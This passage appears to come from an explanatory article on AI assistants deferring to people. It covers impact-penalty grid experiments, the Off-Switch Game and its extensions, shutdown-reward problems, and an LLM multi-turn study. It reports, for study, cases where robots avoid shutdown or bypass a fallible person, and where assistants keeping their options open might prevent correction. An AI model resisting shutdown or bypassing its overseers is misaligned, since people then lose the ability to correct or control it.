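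The paper's experiments used an older method that needs no realistic goal prior. The method penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue 20 randomly generated objectives, compared with doing nothing. In one small grid, an agent that took the direct path to the target would push a crate irreversibly into a corner. The researchers revealed the real objective after ten steps and calculated how well the agent could do from there. Over 1,000 random objectives, the penalized agent did better than an ordinary one 78% of the time. In another grid, where the danger was bumping into a pedestrian, it did better only 49% of the time.

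Waiting works here because the person truthfully reveals the whole goal at a time the assistant can't influence, but real assistants may be able to influence the timing. According to the paper, an assistant trying to keep its own options open might prevent people from correcting it, or wander too far for them to reach it.

### The off switch

Whether an assistant will let itself be corrected is the subject of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can:

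- act at once, which is worth the average of U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the plan exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. It therefore can't be worse than the alternatives, and waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the spare room example, full plan A has a U of 10 or −20. With a prior of 0.9 that U is 10, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9.

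Waiting for the person to decide helps only if their choice depends on U. If the robot believes the off switch is triggered at random, waiting has no advantage. If the robot is certain of U, it has nothing to learn from the person, so it defers only if the person never makes mistakes.

Overconfidence removes the incentive gradually. Suppose the person misjudges the plan with the same probability whether it is good or bad. The robot then prefers waiting only if that probability is below a limit:

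| Prior on goal A | Gain from waiting if the person never errs | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

These limits explain why the assistant in the earlier veto example, with its prior of 0.99, bypassed a person who erred 10% of the time. If the true frequency is 0.9, going ahead loses an average of 0.9 units per plan.

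Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ² × (how steeply the person's approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The gain from letting a person switch a robot off can be negative. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis of the robot's choice to any belief the robot holds and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics.

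In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the facts. Exaggeration reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because it also became worse at selecting which one to propose.

Uncertainty isn't always enough to make a robot defer, either. The table shows that a robot with a perfectly accurate prior of 0.9 still bypasses someone who errs 25% of the time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a robot and a person each have information the other lacks, the robot may avoid shutdown even if the person is fully rational and both want the same thing. Giving either one more information can make the robot wait more often or less often.

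Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown causes new problems. Carey shows that if the reward is large, the robot shuts itself down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly offsets what the robot expects to lose, its behaviour depends on trivial details. The robot lets the person use the switch if avoiding it would leave the robot slightly worse off, but avoids the switch if it could gain slightly by doing so, perhaps by using the switch's parts for something else.

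### When language models ask

Language-model assistants often get incomplete requests and can usually ask about them, but they tend to commit early. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model got the full instruction at once.

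The models hadn't lost much ability, since their best attempts were only moderately worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. When the researchers put all the pieces in one message, most of the loss disappeared, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, gave a full answer too soon, and then relied on that answer even as new information arrived. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the effect may differ in size for newer ones.

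This failure differs from a wrong prior that evidence slowly corrects, because the models received the evidence in plain language and still gave too much weight to their first guess. Asking a question at the start could have prevented some of these errors, but REVOIR's results in the cooking tests showed that asking about everything isn't a good solution.

Developers have to decide how much weight to give the nuisance of a question. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to follow the most plausible reading of an ambiguous request and to state assumptions or ask where appropriate. It also told them to avoid unnecessary questions if a wrong assumption would do little harm and be easy to correct, or if the user expected the model to work with little or no interaction.

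The spare room example supports the exception for mistakes that are easy to correct. At a prior of 0.9, asking before emptying the room is worth 3 if a mistake can't be undone, as before, but only 0.4 if the room can be restored well enough to make the outcome worth 6 instead of −20. If interrupting the person reduces the outcome's value by 1, the assistant should ask only when the mistake can't be undone.

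But an assistant with a prior of 0.99 wouldn't ask, even when the mistake is permanent. A designer who suspects overconfidence can require confirmation before any step that can't be undone, however sure the assistant is. The exception for working with little interaction is harder to defend for these steps, because a person who has left for the day can't stop the van taking the tools to the dump. If the assistant can't reach them, it can still clean the room and leave the tools in boxes.
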